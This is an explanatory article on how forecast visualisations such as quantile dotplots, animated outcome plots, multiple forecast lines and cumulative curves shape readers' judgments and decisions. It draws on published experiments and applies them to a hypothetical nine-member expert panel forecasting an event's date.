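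The psychologists Susan Joslyn and Sonia Savelli found that some people make a similar mistake with temperature forecasts. When shown a range for the overnight low, they thought the top of the range was the next day's high. In both cases, readers mistook a mark showing the forecaster's uncertainty for a fact about the weather.

### Dots that readers can count

A quantile dotplot replaces the band with equal dots stacked above a number line. If it has 20 dots, each stands for a 5% chance, and the stacks are tallest where outcomes are most likely. To find the chance that a bus will come within ten minutes, a reader counts the dots to the left of ten, so three dots mean a 15% chance.

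Kay, Kola, Hullman and Munson developed the quantile dotplot in 2016 to show predicted bus arrival times. People estimated probabilities more accurately from the dots than from a density plot, a smooth curve with the area under it representing probability. To read the density plot, they had to judge what fraction of an irregular area lay to one side of a line.

Fernandes and colleagues (2018) tested whether the dots also improve decisions. According to *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023), each participant decided 40 times when to leave for a bus, and anyone who missed it had to wait for the next one, which came about half an hour later. Some saw only one predicted time, and others saw text, intervals, density plots, dotplots or cumulative curves. People who saw 50 dots earned 97% of the best possible expected payoff, about five percentage points more than those who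 saw only one time. Cumulative curves did nearly as well.

The benchmark's analysis also shows that a perfectly rational participant could have done just as well with the single time. Every bus in the experiment had a different average arrival time, so the average alone identified the full forecast. The dots therefore helped by making the probabilities easier for real people to use.

People new to dotplots may need help understanding them. In a pilot for *From Delays to Densities* (2024), participants were unfamiliar with dotplots and rated them as fuzzier than density plots. After the researchers added an explanation, a second group rated the dotplots as more concrete.

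### Random draws, one after another

Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) proposed showing uncertainty with hypothetical outcome plots, animated charts in which each frame shows one random draw from the forecast. A chart comparing two cities' rainfall would have a mark for each city, and the marks would change height from frame to frame. A viewer judges how often the first city gets more rain by watching how often its mark is higher.

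Hullman and colleagues compared these animations with error bars and with violin plots, which show the whole distribution as a symmetrical shape. People judged the order of two or three quantities much more accurately with the animations. For most questions about a single quantity, they did about equally well with all three formats.

An expert panel could use the same method. Each frame would show a date sampled from a randomly chosen expert's distribution, so over time viewers would see the pooled forecast, including any gap between two camps. But the animation needs a screen and a patient viewer, and newspapers can't quote it.

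### More lines, more trust, up to a point

Charts with one line per forecaster most closely resemble a panel's individual forecasts. In their two other experiments, with 499 Americans in November 2021, Padilla and colleagues used the US hub's forecasts of COVID-19 deaths. People saw a 95% band, a single median line, and charts with two to 15 separate lines, and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. They then predicted whether weekly deaths would rise, fall or stay the same over the next two weeks; deaths fell by 32%.

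These are some of the results from the first experiment, as differences from the band. The researchers coded "decrease" as −1, "stay the same" as 0 and "increase" as +1, so a lower number in the last column means that people came closer to what happened:

| Chart | Trust | Predicted trend |
|---|---|---|
| 95% band | 0 | 0 |
| Median line alone | −10.5 | 0.00 |
| 2 forecasts | −35.9 | −0.12 |
| 4 forecasts | −25.3 | +0.05 |
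| 5 forecasts | −26.4 | −0.68 |
| 6 forecasts | −22.4 | −0.19 |
| 9 forecasts | −19.5 | −0.54 |
| 15 forecasts | −18.6 | −0.49 |

Participants' trust rose as the researchers added lines, and levelled off at six to nine lines. They trusted the band and the single median most, but made some of the worst predictions with them.

The finding on trust is solid, but the finding on accuracy is weaker than it looks. Both experiments used the same forecast week, so the accuracy result depends on one outcome. That outcome may partly reflect a gap in reporting, because the final week included Thanksgiving. People's predictions also moved sharply one way when the chart went from four lines to five, then back when it went to six, so which forecasts are shown must matter as well as how many. In the second experiment, adding the most pessimistic forecast moved people's predictions away from the outcome,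 but the same change would have looked like an improvement if deaths had risen.

In the second experiment, 49 of the 99 people who saw two forecast lines said they were unsure of the trend, compared with five of those who saw the band. A report that gives both 2047 and 2116 could also leave readers unsure, which is a reasonable response to a panel so divided.

People could usually count the lines on a chart with eight, but most failed when 14 or 15 lines were packed into a narrow range. When asked why the forecasts differed, about a third correctly mentioned different models or assumptions. But 35 people thought each line used data from a different state, although the forecasts were labeled as national.

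In an earlier experiment, reported in *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions*, Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues (2022) tested 34 kinds of chart of the same deaths on 2,549 people. Charts showing forecasts from all the available models, or from six chosen by an expert, consistently made people think that they and others were at greater risk. The experiment did not test whether these perceptions of risk were accurate.

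### Choosing which forecasts to draw

A panel may have hundreds of members, so someone has to choose which forecasts to draw as lines. *Striking a Balance* (2024) tested one method on COVID-19 forecasts from five different weeks, with 24 to 44 forecasts from each. Software sorted the forecasts into eight groups by their values in the final week they covered and drew one line from each group. A lone outlier counted as its own group, so it stayed on the chart.

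In the first experiment, with 695 people, each person saw one type of chart, guessed the number of deaths four weeks ahead and marked a range of possible outcomes. They then saw what had happened and rated their surprise from 0 to 100. The table compares four of the charts with a chart of every forecast:

| Chart | Odds that the reader's range contained the outcome | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Eight chosen lines | no significant change | 9 points lower |
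| 95% band | 45% lower | 6 points higher |
| Violin plots | 61% lower | 11 points higher |
| Mean line alone | 82% lower | 10 points higher |

People who saw the eight lines also made the best guesses. On a chart 600 pixels high, their average error was about 15 pixels smaller than that of people who saw every line. Because the researchers had recruited the eight-line group seven weeks after the others, and its members were younger, the researchers ran a second experiment with 389 new people. This time the average error was 10 pixels smaller, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), and the drop in surprise was almost the same as before.

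Reducing readers' surprise matters to forecasters who will have to face those readers again, as the *AI 2027* team did. The violin plots tended to get the highest trust ratings and the chart showing every line the lowest, but few of the differences were significant. As in Padilla's experiments, the charts people trusted most were not the ones that prepared them best.

Eight or nine lines may be too few to show a divided panel. Zou and colleagues found that people who saw 22 lines recognised two clusters more often than people who saw nine. When the question was only about the forecasts for 2099, people who saw nine lines recognised two clusters no better than people who saw a band. If a panel has two camps, the caption should therefore state this, so that readers don't have to spot the gap themselves.

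Drawing the outlying forecasts faintly can also lead readers to take them less seriously. In a second experiment, with 796 people, Zou and colleagues found that readers who saw the extreme lines at about a quarter of full strength were up to 23 percentage points less likely to accept the highest forecast as a realistic limit. Only 2% said they could not see the faintest lines, so most had seen them and discounted them. Drawing the extreme lines thinner had no clear effect.

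### How readers combine forecasts that conflict

*Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts* (Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each with 500 people, on how readers combine several forecasts shown in a chart. Many tried to average the forecasts by eye, while others picked one and ignored the rest. Some relied on incidental features of the chart, such as the point where two lines crossed or the caps at the ends of error bars. The average answer may therefore look sensible even though many readers used only one of the forecasts.

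Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025), in *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*, studied how people act on several forecasts, each drawn as a cumulative curve. Participants managed a Red Cross budget for alpaca farmers in Peru. Sending blankets cost $1,000 a night, and not sending them before a freezing night cost $5,000, so it paid to send them whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Seven weather agencies gave different forecasts. Some participants saw all seven curves, and others saw only a shaded area between the two outermost curves.

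The two charts led to almost the same decisions. On average, people gave the coldest forecast about three times as much weight as the warmest. Decision theorists disagree about whether such caution is a mistake when nobody knows which forecaster is right.

The result changed in a second experiment, where 19 curves lay close together and one lay far away. When the lone curve was the warm one, most people appeared to ignore it. When it was the cold one, an estimated 39% gave the cold end so little weight that they were probably ignoring it too. These people dismissed the only forecast of frost because it was an outlier. Similarly, only one COVID-19 model predicted the surge of July 2021.

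The shaded area avoids this problem because its edges stay in the same place however many forecasts lie near them. But a single extreme forecast can set an edge. If one panelist answered "never", the area would stretch across most of the chart.

### Win probability and vote share

Election forecasters can publish the share of the vote they expect a candidate to get or the chance that the candidate will win. If the expected share in a two-way race is 52%, and the forecast is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 2 points, the chance of winning is 84%. If the expected share rises to 53%, the chance of winning rises to 93%. A race that sounds close when forecasters report a 52% share sounds safe when they report the same forecast as an 84% chance of winning.

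Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, compared forecasts given as win probabilities with forecasts given as vote shares in experiments with Americans. Win probabilities made people more certain of the result, and many people confused the two numbers. In a game that charged players for voting, players were less likely to vote when the win probability was lopsided, while vote shares had no clear effect. The game gives only a rough idea of how much forecasts affect turnout in real elections.

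Skilled forecasters can also confuse a share with a chance, as at least one superforecaster on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel did. Printing both numbers with labels ("52% of the vote, which gives an 84% chance of winning") should help, because either number alone can mislead readers.

### Errors that survive good design

Even with the chart formats that work best, people still make some mistakes, such as focusing too much on the central line. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) tested intervals, animated draws, density plots and 20-dot plots, each with and without a line marking the mean. Adding the line made people ignore the uncertainty slightly more when they estimated effect sizes and made decisions. The bias was small, so it is a weak reason to leave the median off a chart.

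Showing only the central line does much more harm. In *Striking a Balance*, people who saw only the mean line still knew it could be wrong, and marked a range around it. But their ranges were just over half as wide as those of people who saw eight forecasts, and far less likely to contain the outcome.

Emphasis draws readers' attention. One chart in the same study used darker lines for paths that more forecasters had chosen. People who saw this chart marked less accurate ranges than people who saw every line in the same shade. One participant used the highest and lowest of the darkest lines as the limits of their range, reasoning that more consensus meant a higher probability. This inference is reasonable if the forecasters are independent, but not if they share the same data or the same mistake.

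Finally, reading a probability correctly doesn't guarantee a good decision. The participants in the alpaca experiments had passed a test on cumulative curves, which let them read the chance of freezing directly off the chart. Yet the average person sent blankets only when that chance reached about 31%, although the right threshold was 20%. At least 23 said they were being cautious for the animals' sake, including one who waited for a 30% chance. A sentence stating the threshold ("send blankets if the chance is 20% or more") might fix this, but a better chart can't.

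### The nine-member panel drawn three ways

Panel 1 is a hypothetical example of how these findings apply to a panel of experts. Its members expect an event in 2028, 2029, 2030, 2032, 2035, 2045, 2060, 2100 and 2200.

The first chart shows the median, 2035, with an error bar covering the middle half of the forecasts, from 2030 to 2060. A typical reader would probably say "around 2035, and by 2060 at the latest", because readers tend to take the furthest mark as the limit. They would not know that two of the nine experts forecast 2100 or later.

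The second chart has nine dots on a line of years, one for each expert. Readers can see that five experts say 2035 or earlier and that two say 2100 or later. But someone used to quantile dotplots would read five dots out of nine as a 56% chance by 2035, which would be correct only if every expert were certain of their own date and equally likely to be right. The chart also needs a scale that stretches the early years, because on an ordinary scale the first five dots would crowd into 4% of the width.

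The third chart has nine cumulative curves, so it needs each expert's own uncertainty. Suppose that each expert thinks the event is equally likely to happen in every year in which it hasn't happened yet, and that the year they gave is their median. With t as the number of years after 2026 and w as the expert's median wait, the chance that the event has happened is

**P(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/w)**

The three charts would then lead to these readings:

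| Question | Error bar | Nine dots | Nine curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has it happened by 2035? | about even | 5 of 9 experts say yes | 4% to 96%, average 48% |
| Has it happened by 2060? | almost certainly | 7 of 9 say yes | 13% to over 99%, average 72% |
| Will it come after 2100? | practically ruled out | 1 of 9 says yes | 0% to 74%, average 17% |

Only the curves show both how far the experts disagree and how unsure each one is. They are also the hardest to read, and readers won't work out the averages in the last column by eye. Someone who dismissed the flattest curve as an outlier, as many people did in the alpaca experiment, would put the chance of an arrival after 2100 at about 10% instead of 17%. Someone who trusted only one of the steep curves on the left would put it close to zero.

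Sarma and colleagues suggest that highlighting the median forecast might lead people to rely on it, though they have not tested this. Relying on it would be a mistake on this chart, because the median curve, from the expert who said 2035, gives only a 0.3% chance of an arrival after 2100. A thick line for the average of the nine curves would reach 50% in 2036, only a year later than the median, and would still show the 17% chance of an arrival after 2100.
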